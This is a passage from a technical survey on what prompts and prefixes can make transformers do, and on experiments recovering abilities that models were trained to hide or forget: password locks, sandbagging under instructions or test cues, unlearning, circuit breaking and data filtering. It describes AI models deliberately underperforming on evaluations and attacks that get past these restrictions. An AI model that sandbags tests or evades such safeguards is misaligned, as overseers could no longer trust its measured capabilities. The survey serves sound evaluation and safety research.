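Theorists have proved that prompts can make a fixed transformer approximate any function in a broad class, even if its weights are random. They have also proved that for some transformers, no prompt of any length can fit a certain dataset of two examples. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the transformer, the inputs and the contents of the prompt.

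### What a prefix changes in an attention layer

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) analysed prefix-tuning, which inserts learned vectors at every layer. Soft and hard prompts are special cases of prefixes, so the limits of prefix-tuning also apply to them.

An attention layer gives each pair of tokens a score, x_iᵀHx_j, where x_i and x_j are the tokens' vectors and H is a matrix that depends on the weights. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share of attention that token i gives to token j is

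A_ij = exp(x_iᵀHx_j) / Σ_r exp(x_iᵀHx_r)

and the layer's output for token i is a weighted average,

t_i = Σ_j A_ij Vx_j

where V is another matrix that depends on the weights.

A prefix vector s adds the term exp(x_iᵀHs) to the denominator and leaves the numerators for the other tokens as they were. If a_i is the share that token i now gives to the prefix, the new shares and the new output are

A′_ij = (1 − a_i) A_ij

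t′_i = a_i Vs + (1 − a_i) t_i

The prefix therefore shrinks all the old shares by the same factor and pulls the output towards the fixed vector Vs.

Suppose a token attends to two others, and the exponentials of their scores are 3 and 1. They receive 75% and 25% of the attention. Adding a prefix vector whose score has an exponential of 4 takes half of the attention and leaves the two tokens with 37.5% and 12.5%, still a ratio of 3:1. If the two tokens contribute the values 8 and 0 and the prefix contributes 2, the output changes from 6 to ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4. Fine-tuning can change H, the matrix used to compute the scores, so it could turn the ratio into 1:3.

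A prefix of several vectors can shift the output in different directions, depending on how a token's attention is divided among them. When Petrov and colleagues trained such prefixes, this division barely changed with the input, so a long prefix behaved much like a single vector.

### Skills that a prefix can and cannot bring out

To see how this affects whole tasks, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of digits and then tried to teach them new tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

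| Original training | New task | With a prefix | With changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0 | 85 |
| Four tasks, mixed at random | Any one of the four | 90–98 | not reported |
| Four tasks, mixed at random | Sort in ascending order and add 1 to each digit | 93 | not reported |
| Four tasks, mixed at random | Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | 0–1 | 92 |

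The first model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning could reverse this order, but the prefix could not. The other models had learned four tasks, which were sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2 to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform. A prefix could select one of these tasks or combine two of them. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer works on all four tasks in parallel and that the prefix's constant bias on its output determines which result the following MLP uses.

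The counting task is the most informative failure because LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, solved it with exactly as many trained numbers as the prefix had, so being too small does not explain the prefix's failure. These are toy models, and the researchers leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. They also don't settle whether text placed after the content, as in many attacks on chatbots, can do more than a prefix. It might, because how the model processes such text depends on what comes before it.

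Petrov and colleagues argue that if prompts cannot teach new skills, the success of adversarial prompts suggests that safety training masks unwanted skills without removing them. This inference is reasonable for short prompts, but it fails if the prompt contains the missing skill.

### Attention patterns in deeper layers

The 3:1 ratio is safe only within one layer and only if that layer's inputs stay the same. A prefix in the first layer changes what the second layer receives. Write u for Vs and H for the second layer's matrix. In a simplified model without MLPs, the second layer's score for tokens i and j becomes

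a_i a_j uᵀHu + a_j(1 − a_i) t_iᵀHu + a_i(1 − a_j) uᵀHt_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j) t_iᵀHt_j

The third term depends on the content of token j, so the prefix can now make some tokens attract more attention than others. Only the last term compares the content of the two tokens, and it still uses the original H. Roughly, a prefix could make the second layer attend more to every number in a text, but could not give that layer a new rule for matching numbers with names.

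In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues dispute the common explanation that prefixes perform poorly because they cannot alter attention patterns. They trained prefixes for two language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and examined attention in the last layer. After they removed the attention going to the prefix and rescaled the rest, the pattern among the ordinary tokens had changed markedly. They also measured how similar the smaller model's internal representations were to the original ones, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity was 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.80 with 64 vectors, and 0.998 with LoRA.

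This is compatible with the theorem, because the last layer receives inputs that the prefixes in all earlier layers have altered. It refutes the broader claim that prefixes leave attention patterns unchanged in deep models. But the attention maps come from one example from each of two datasets. The similarity scores measure how much a model changed, not whether the change was useful, and LoRA performed better while changing the representations far less.

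### Two examples that no prompt can fit

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) used the limits of a single layer to prove an impossibility result. Their dataset has two inputs of two tokens each. Both inputs end in the same token, but the task requires a different output for that token in each.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the layer outputs numbers instead of vectors and that we can ignore the steps after attention. Without a prompt, it outputs 1 for the first input and −1 for the second, but the task requires 2 and −2. The last token is the same in both inputs, so it divides its attention among the prompt's vectors in the same way and receives the same average value p from them. The new output is a weighted average of the old output and p. This means p must be greater than 2 to turn 1 into 2, and less than −2 to turn −1 into −2. No p can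 be both, so no prompt works, however long it is.

The full proof works with vectors, accounts for the MLP, and constructs such a dataset for any single layer that meets some mild conditions. In an experiment with three of these datasets, lengthening the prompt reduced the error only up to a certain point, while fine-tuning the MLP brought it almost to zero.

The researchers tailor the dataset to one particular layer, and another layer might fit it easily. For deeper transformers, they prove a limit only if each layer changes its input so mildly that different inputs always produce different outputs. No prompt can then fit a dataset that requires identical outputs for different inputs. A language model rarely has to meet this requirement, because it can give the same answer from different output vectors.

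### Selecting a task from the training data

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive limits from the training data, without reference to attention. A model trained on sequences from many tasks predicts best if it works out which task the current sequence comes from. An ideal model would do this by Bayes' rule,

w(τ | s) ∝ P(s | τ) w(τ)

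where w(τ) is the share of task τ in the training data and P(s | τ) is the probability that task τ would produce the prompt s. A long enough prompt can make the model almost certain of one task that the training data covered. It can't raise the probability of a task from zero, which is why a substantially new task is out of reach.

The researchers tested this with coin flips. They trained a small transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on sequences of flips from coins, each with a chance of heads chosen at random between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the best prediction is that the next flip will be heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2).

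The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of six flips, an ideal model predicts a 25% chance of heads if one flip was heads and 12.5% if none was, and it keeps revising its estimate with each new flip. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 prompts of this length, and none gave the best possible predictions. A soft prompt of six vectors did so in both networks. It put them into a state of near certainty about the coin's bias, which six ordinary flips could not do.

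The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. After six heads in ten flips, the optimal prediction is a 76% chance of heads on the next flip, because the 80% coin is then 16 times as likely as the 20% coin. A model that starts with every bias equally likely predicts 58%. No prompt of ordinary flips can make that model predict as if only two coins existed, because its probability distribution over biases has a single peak after any sequence. Soft prompts improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning succeeded in both networks.

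There are exceptions for unusual training data. If a model has seen only two kinds of coin, with chances of heads of ⅓ and ⅔, a prompt with as many heads as tails leaves both coins equally likely. An idealised predictor trained on every computable process could imitate any of them after a suitable prompt, although the prompt might have to be extremely long. Large language models have such varied training data that it is hard to say which tasks are substantially new to them.

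The Bayesian account also does not fully cover soft prompts, which are unlike anything in the training data. Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt could make even an untrained transformer predict the two-coin mixture fairly well, though its predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used to train the prompt. Soft prompts had little effect on the untrained LSTM.

### Prompts that contain the function

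Petrov and colleagues themselves proved that prompts can be very powerful in a suitable transformer. Consider a model that reads one token and answers with one token. If its vocabulary has three tokens, there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign answers to inputs. A hard prompt of one token can select at most three of them. The researchers constructed a transformer in which one soft vector selects any assignment, and the same design works for a vocabulary of any size V. The vector is

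(m(1)/V, m(2)/V, …, m(V)/V)

where m(k) is the answer to input k. The transformer only has to read out the right entry. This does not contradict their limits, because looking up an entry requires no new attention pattern. As they point out, anyone who already had such a table would not need a learning algorithm.

In 2023 Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for every function that maps one sequence of numbers to another and whose output changes at a limited rate. They round the inputs and outputs to a grid, number the possible functions on the grid, and construct a transformer that applies whichever function the prompt specifies. With one input between 0 and 1 and a grid spacing of 0.1, there are ten possible inputs, ten possible outputs and 10¹⁰ functions, so the prompt needs ten decimal digits, as many as it would take to list the ten outputs. With two inputs and two outputs, it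 needs 200 digits. In a follow-up paper, Petrov and colleagues showed that prefixes can also make a suitably designed transformer approximate any sequence-to-sequence function, again without changing its attention pattern.

These proofs let the theorist choose the transformer's weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed this condition. They proved that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function whose output varies gradually with its input (a Hölder function). The method has three steps:

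1. Collect n examples, each consisting of an input x_i and the function's value y_i, possibly with some noise.
2. Estimate the function at a new input x by averaging the values y_i with weights exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²), so that nearby examples count most. The number h sets how near is near enough.
3. Construct one prompt vector for each example, so that the attention layer computes this average.

If the examples are 5 at input 0, 7 at input 1 and 3 at input 2, and h is 0.5, the estimate at input 0.9 is 6.4. Statisticians have used this method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, since the 1960s.

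The third step works because attention is itself an average weighted by exponentials. The exponent in the second step can be rewritten as

−‖x‖²/2h² + x·x_i/h² − ‖x_i‖²/2h²

The first part is the same for every example and cancels out of the average, so each prompt vector only has to produce the remaining score for every x and contribute the value y_i. These requirements give m + 2 linear equations for an input with m coordinates. With random weights, the equations have a solution with probability 1 as long as the model's vectors have at least m + 2 entries. Adding a constant to all the prompt's scores makes the input's attention to itself negligible.

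Wang and colleagues' impossibility proof does not apply here because the whole input is one token. Different inputs divide their attention differently among the prompt's vectors, so they don't all receive the same value p.

The cost depends on the number of dimensions in which the inputs really vary, d. Apart from slowly growing factors, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2α/(2α + d))

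where α measures how smoothly the function varies and is at most 1. With α = 1 and d = 2, halving the error takes four times as many prompt vectors. With d = 20, it takes 2,048 times as many. The individual vectors may also have to grow. For given weights, the bound on their size increases in proportion to n^(2/(2α + d)), which is √n when α = 1 and d = 2. In a fully random transformer, widening the model first reduces the size of the vectors and later increases it.

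### Whether the model or the prompt supplies the computation

A proof that a prompt exists doesn't show that an adversary could find it. In experiments with a fully random transformer, Hsu and Lai's constructed prompt matched the statistical estimator almost exactly, but gradient descent failed to find a useful prompt. They attribute this failure to numerical problems caused by very large attention scores. Their construction avoids the search by solving the equations directly, but it requires the model's weights and examples of the function.

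Those examples are also why the construction gives the adversary so little. Each prompt vector encodes one of them, and the transformer only computes a weighted average, which a few lines of code could do. Someone who can write the prompt can therefore estimate the function just as well without the model. Apart from computing time, an adversary gains only what the model itself contributes.

One way to check whether the computation comes from the prompt or the model is to compare the prompt's capacity with the number of questions the model answers correctly. A hard prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains at most 300 bits, enough to record the answers to 300 yes-or-no questions. If the model answers thousands of varied questions correctly with that prompt, the model must be supplying most of the computation. This check is much weaker for soft prompts, because 20 vectors with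 4,096 entries each, stored at 16 bits per entry, can hold 1.3 million bits.

An evaluator must then test the prompt on new inputs and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model. They should also try a small model or a simple statistical method on the adversary's examples. If either alternative does as well, the original model's training added little. Hsu and Lai's prompts fail this test by design because they work with random weights. An untrained transformer has made near-optimal coin predictions, so even good results on new sequences are weak evidence without such a control.

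The prefixes that selected one of four digit tasks pass the test more convincingly. There are about a billion sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7, so one vector could not store the sorted version of each. The same method also failed on a task that required skills the model lacked. By contrast, Nordby's chess prompts lowered the loss but did not get the model to play legal moves reliably.

In practice, a soft prompt usually both carries information from its training examples, such as facts or a format, and selects a procedure that the model has already learned. For a capability restriction, the important comparison is between what an adversary can do with the prompted model and what they could do with the same examples but no access to the model.

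### The difficulty of finding a hard prompt

An adversary who can only send text is limited to hard prompts, which are made from a finite set of tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard when the prompt's length is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the answers. A fast method that worked for every transformer and task would therefore also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method, including many scheduling and routing problems.

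The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. For any such list, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task for which a good enough prompt exists exactly when all the conditions can be met at once. Finding such a prompt stays hard even if the task consists of a single question and answer, and if the model always outputs its most likely token.

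They also proved that the length of a hard prompt limits its effect. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence on later tokens fades, and the average loss per token hardly changes. Some answers are out of reach because there are too few short prompts. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 1,110 prompts of one to three tokens but a million answers of six tokens. A short prompt can still strongly affect the first words of an answer, which then influence the rest.

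If the prompt is much longer than the question and the answer, the question has too little influence, and the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answer can avoid both this problem and the fading influence of short prompts, at least for some transformers and tasks. Both problems are proved only for lengths beyond thresholds that depend on the model, and the theorems do not specify these thresholds for real models.

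For some transformers, a prompt with about as many tokens as there are training examples can fit all the examples but fail on nearly everything else. An adversary who wants a prompt to work on new questions may therefore need many more training examples than the prompt has tokens.

NP-hardness describes the worst case over all transformers and tasks, so it doesn't guarantee that prompts for a particular model are hard to find. Yu and colleagues built their transformers to encode difficult logic problems, whereas developers train theirs to respond to instructions, which should make useful prompts easier to find. Even 3-SAT is often easy in practice, and standard programs routinely solve large instances from industry. An adversary also needs only one prompt that works well enough for one model. They can start from prompts that worked on other models or, with white-box access, use gradients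 to guide the search.

To rely on useful prompts being hard to find, a developer would need evidence that this is true for the specific model and withheld task. Cryptographers face the same requirement because a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to guess.

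## Experiments on models with hidden or removed abilities

If no prompt gets a model to perform a task, the model may lack the ability, or the search may have missed the right prompt. Researchers can test which is true by restricting a model themselves. They measure how well it performs the task, train it to hide or lose the ability, and then measure how much of the original performance each method of eliciting the ability restores.

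### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, wanted to know whether developers can discover everything their models are able to do. They took a strong model and a much weaker one, and trained the strong model on the combined dataset

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

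where x is a problem, such as a programming exercise. The strong model learns to imitate the weak one unless the password surrounds the problem. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the examples with weak answers contained some other sentence, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would respond only to the real password.

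The tester then tries to restore the ability without knowing the password, and measures how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores the attempt closes. If the model solves 10% of the problems when locked, 50% with the password and 40% after the elicitation attempt, the attempt has closed 75% of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues' definitions also address whether an ability comes from the model or the prompt. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it show the ability, and a prompt that supplies the ability itself is not reasonable. For example, a prompt that tests whether a model can translate French words may tell it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary.

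A perfect search over inputs would always defeat a password lock, because the password is itself a hard prompt that restores the whole ability. The experiments can only measure how difficult it is to restore the ability without the password.

### What fine-tuning recovers

Greenblatt and colleagues locked four abilities: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The strong models had 7 billion weights, and most of the weak ones had 1 billion.

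Fine-tuning on a small number of good solutions removed the locks. On the three tasks with long answers, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. One solution cannot teach a model mathematics, so the fine-tuning must have revealed an ability that was already there. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on programs could unlock mathematics, even when each had its own password.

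The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their full ability, regardless of the number of answers. An evaluator who has only mediocre examples could therefore underestimate a model's abilities.

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to check answers, not example solutions. It recovered most of the ability on programs and code explanations. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor solver that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

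In one control, training on a few of the weak model's own answers unexpectedly raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks. Further training can evidently weaken a lock whatever the examples contain, but the effect was small compared with that of training on good solutions.

All these methods change the weights, so they show that the locks were shallow, but not that an adversary who controls only the inputs could open them. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of prompts and jailbreaks because they made no special effort to train the models to resist either.

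### Inputs compared with changes to the model

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering as ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Some of their models had only a password lock. Others also had circuit breaking, which trains a model so that both its answers and its internal activations on the restricted task differ from the original ones. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities in the 2025 study but steering failed. When the task was to write code, only fine-tuning worked, according to the same paper.

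*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same locked models, as well as larger models whose only restriction was an instruction to underperform. Two of its methods change only the input. One puts five solved examples before the question, and the other writes the opening words of the model's answer, which is possible only if the interface allows it. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with MMLU results in the first four rows.

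| Restriction | Model | No method | Opening words supplied | Five solved examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to underperform | Mistral, 24 billion weights | 24.3 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Instruction to underperform | Qwen3, 32 billion | 27.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 57.1 | 63.6 |
| Instruction to underperform | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 62.4 |
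| Instruction to underperform | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 16.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 74.5 | not reported |
| Password lock | Mistral, base version | not reported | 57.0 | 57.8 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password lock | Mistral, chat version | not reported | 50.3 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Password lock and circuit breaking | Mistral, base version | not reported | 60.8 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Password lock and circuit breaking | Mistral, chat version | not reported | 25.4 | 28.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

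On the models with only a password lock, both input methods beat both kinds of fine-tuning. This looks like the reverse of what Greenblatt and colleagues found, but the fine-tuning was probably too brief for a fair comparison. In the experiments on instructed models, it used only four correct answers, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The results were also unstable, and LoRA's accuracy on the password-locked base model had a standard deviation of 12 points over five runs.

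Circuit breaking protected the chat version of Mistral well, as neither input method scored far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On the base version, the solved examples also stopped working, but supplying the opening words gave 60.8% accuracy, slightly more than on the model without circuit breaking. An adversary needs only one working method, so circuit breaking did not secure the base version.

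The study does not report how the locked models scored with the password, so the share of performance recovered is unknown. Both input methods are very simple, and an optimised prompt might recover more. Niyigaba and colleagues' method, which adjusts selected attention heads inside the model, achieved the highest score on the circuit-broken chat version, 39.2%.

### How artificial a password lock is

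Le and colleagues examined what a lock looks like inside a model. They compared the activations with and without the password and found the direction v, a vector of length one, in which the two differ on average. They then replaced each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

This replaces h's component along v with t, the average value when the password is present. The edit is the same for every question, so it cannot contain any answers. Applying it at a few well-chosen layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The edit requires control over the model's internals, so it is not an input attack, but it shows how simple these locks are.

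In one small model, the value along v was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the value reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to 0 recovered only 26% of the ability. Le and colleagues think this explains why steering had failed, since adding a vector has little effect unless it moves the activation past the threshold.

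Real restrictions may differ from password locks. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a model could hide an ability for other reasons, and that its behavior could depend on context in much more complicated ways. The ability in a password-locked model is also unusually prominent, because the researchers trained the model to perform the task well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform in tests, adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training or because of their own reasoning about the situation.

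Most locks are added to a finished model. To test how much this matters, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but the total was still small.

Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to create a lock without a fixed password. They rewarded a model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested, in varying words, that it was taking a test. The model scored 85% without this cue and 4% with it, and the same kind of edit recovered 99% of the difference. But locks made by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used almost perpendicular directions, and an edit fitted to one did not unlock the others. The edit also failed on models with circuit breaking. Success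 against one artificial lock is therefore limited evidence about another, and even weaker evidence about the safety training of a commercial model.

### Recovering what a model was trained to forget

A password lock leaves the ability intact by design, whereas unlearning is supposed to remove it, so someone testing an unlearned model doesn't know in advance whether any of the ability remains.

In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Asked to name Harry's two best friends, the model answered "Sarah and Tom". Schwinn and colleagues then trained soft prompts of 1 to 20 vectors to make the model begin its reply as though it knew the answer, and placed them after the question. With such a prompt, the model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger.

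They measured recovery on 55 questions with short answers.

| Model | Method | Outputs checked per question | Questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Plain question | 1 | 34.5 |
| Unlearned | Plain question | 1 | 3.6 |
| Unlearned | Repeated random sampling | 100 | 27.8 |
| Unlearned | One learned vector, ordinary output | 100 | 25.5 |
| Unlearned | One learned vector, text read from every layer | 100 per layer | 30.9 |
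| Unlearned | Learned vectors combined with random sampling | many | 38.2 |

The 30.9% is weaker evidence than it seems that a single vector restored nearly everything the model had forgotten, because a question counted as answered if the right word appeared in any of the outputs. The researchers checked the output at 100 stages of the vector's training, and at each stage they also turned the activations of the model's intermediate layers into text.

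If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions, but pooling them still has a large effect. Random sampling without any learned vector raised the score from 3.6% to 27.8%.

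The average success per attempt is a better measure of what the vectors contributed. It was 3.6% for random sampling and 9.7% for learned vectors that produced the intended opening. The original model scored 34.5%, so the vectors closed about a fifth of the gap between random sampling and the original model. The combined methods could make the unlearned model appear more knowledgeable than the original because the original had only one attempt per question.

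Schwinn and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that a model should not reveal sensitive information even after many attempts. This is reasonable if the adversary can check the answers, as someone looking for a password can by trying each candidate. An adversary who can't check them has a hundred answers, most of them wrong, and no way to tell which are right.

### Whether the answer came from the model

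Soft prompts can hold a lot of text. Kuratov and colleagues, for example, stored thousands of tokens in 16 vectors. An adversary who already knows an answer can therefore train a soft prompt that makes a model output it, even if the model never learned it.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed that training a prompt on the answer cannot reveal whether a model remembers it. They compared a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about invented authors, versions that had then unlearned them by seven methods, and the original model, which had never seen them. For each fact, they counted how many trained prompt vectors it took to make the model produce the right text. The average was 2.95 for the model that knew the facts, 3.07 for the one that had never seen them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for the unlearned versions.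 None of the differences was statistically significant. With ten vectors, they could also make a model output a string of more than 400 random characters.

Schwinn and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem in two ways. They trained the vectors to produce only an opening that does not contain the answer. They also trained a single vector on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, where the pooled score was 28.6%. This vector could not have stored the answers to questions it was not trained on. One vector also generally worked better than 20, the opposite of what one would expect if the vectors were storing answers.

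Given these controls, the unlearned model probably still contained some of the knowledge, but the headline figure overstates how much an adversary could use. Running the same search on a model that was never trained on the books would show how many answers are correct by chance.

### Eight unlearning methods under stronger tests

The Harry Potter model used only one, early approach to unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The methods were meant to remove knowledge of biology that could be misused. The researchers tested for this knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

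The researchers tried five ways of finding text prompts and six ways of tampering with the model's activations or weights. Each attack had to work for any question, so it could not force the right answer to a particular one. The table shows the test score, in per cent, after the best attack of each type. The last column shows how well the unlearned model holds a conversation, with 1 as the maximum.

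| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text prompt | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
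| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.78 |

Text prompts recovered only 1 to 14 points, and none got an unlearned model above 39%. Even these gains may not all be recovered knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same test, so a prompt could raise the score a little by changing how the model guesses.

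Tampering raised seven of the eight models to between 57% and 71%, well above what that trick achieves. Fine-tuning was especially effective, undoing the unlearning within 16 updates. The exception was a model whose unlearning method was designed to resist tampering, but that method left it barely able to hold a conversation. All the models that remained useful evidently still had the knowledge in their weights, although the text prompts did not elicit it.

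Che and colleagues classify learned changes to embeddings as tampering, although soft prompts leave the weights unchanged. The difference between the two columns of attack scores therefore corresponds to what a user can and cannot do through a text interface, and not purely to whether an attack changes the inputs or the model.

The same experiments suggest a way to estimate the danger from prompts that nobody has found. The researchers saved several versions of each model during unlearning, 65 in total. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the removed ability as the best text prompt did. When the UK AI Security Institute contributed attacks that most of the research team had no access to, this held for 60 of the 65. If brief fine-tuning cannot restore an ability, a text prompt probably cannot either. A failed fine-tuning attack is therefore more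 informative than a failed search for prompts, but this pattern was observed on versions of a single model and is not guaranteed to hold.

### Never teaching the ability

If unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to the same biology test. A filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed between 8% and 9% of the training documents.

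The researchers removed test questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. The average score on four tests of general ability barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. The unfiltered model did not know the subject well, so these results are weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

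O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model, which allows a direct comparison between suppressing knowledge and never teaching it.

| Test | Circuit breaking, unfiltered data | Filtered data, no circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | resists better | resists less well |
| Optimised text in the prompt | resists less well on average | resists better on average |
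| Passage containing the answer in the prompt | resists | fails |
| Further training on unrelated text | fails quickly | resists |
| Further training on text about the subject | fails much sooner | resists for up to 10,000 updates |
| Training on the subject and a passage in the prompt | fails | fails |

Further training on unrelated text gives the clearest evidence of a difference between hidden and missing knowledge. The researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles, which are unlikely to teach the specialised biology in the test. This still undid the circuit breaking, so the knowledge must have remained in the model after circuit breaking. The filtered models' scores did not change, as expected if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

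Filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by later training could. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 300 million tokens a large amount in absolute terms. Someone who can fine-tune a model can usually afford to train it for longer, and the researchers expect the supply of suitable text to be the main obstacle.

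An adversary who controls only the inputs must supply something different for each kind of restriction. For a password-locked model, the input only has to signal that the model should use an ability it already has, and one sentence is enough. An unlearned model may still respond to such a signal, but text prompts have rarely provided an effective one. For an untaught model, the input has to contain the knowledge itself. This agrees with the theoretical limits on prompting, under which a prompt can select and combine existing skills more easily than it can create a new one.

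O'Brien and colleagues tested the last case with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a scientific paper's summary that contained the answer. Filtered models answered well with the summary because they lacked particular facts but could still understand a text. This is an exception to the pattern Che and colleagues found, since these models resisted long fine-tuning but answered well as soon as a prompt supplied the facts.

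The adversary may gain little from this because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. The danger is greater if the model has a search tool and finds the passage itself, or if it can do something with the information that the adversary cannot. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist both the passages and the solved examples, and the combination of filtering and circuit breaking performed best across the attacks. Only an adversary who could also fine-tune the model got past both protections.

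Filtering training data works better for withholding some tasks than others. Earlier studies removed toxic and other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which requires no specialised knowledge.

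## Restrictions built to block reuse, and how they were tested

Unlearning and data filtering target particular abilities. Other defences try to stop people from reusing a model for purposes its developer did not approve. A developer can train the model to resist such reuse, change how it runs, or monitor its queries. Standard protection against adversarial examples is not enough, since the adversarially trained classifier of 2018 was as easy to reprogram as the ordinary one.

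### Locking a model to one kind of data

In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to work on authorised data and fail on everything else. They suggest the method could help a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants to prevent its use on teenagers.

The training minimises

L_a − min(β, α · L_u · D)

where L_a is the error on authorised data and L_u the error on unauthorised data. Training therefore pushes the first error down and the second up. D measures how far apart the network's internal features are for the two kinds of data, α is a scaling factor, and the cap β keeps the second term from dominating. Without D, training might alter only the network's last step and leave the features alike. A few labelled examples could then restore the blocked performance.

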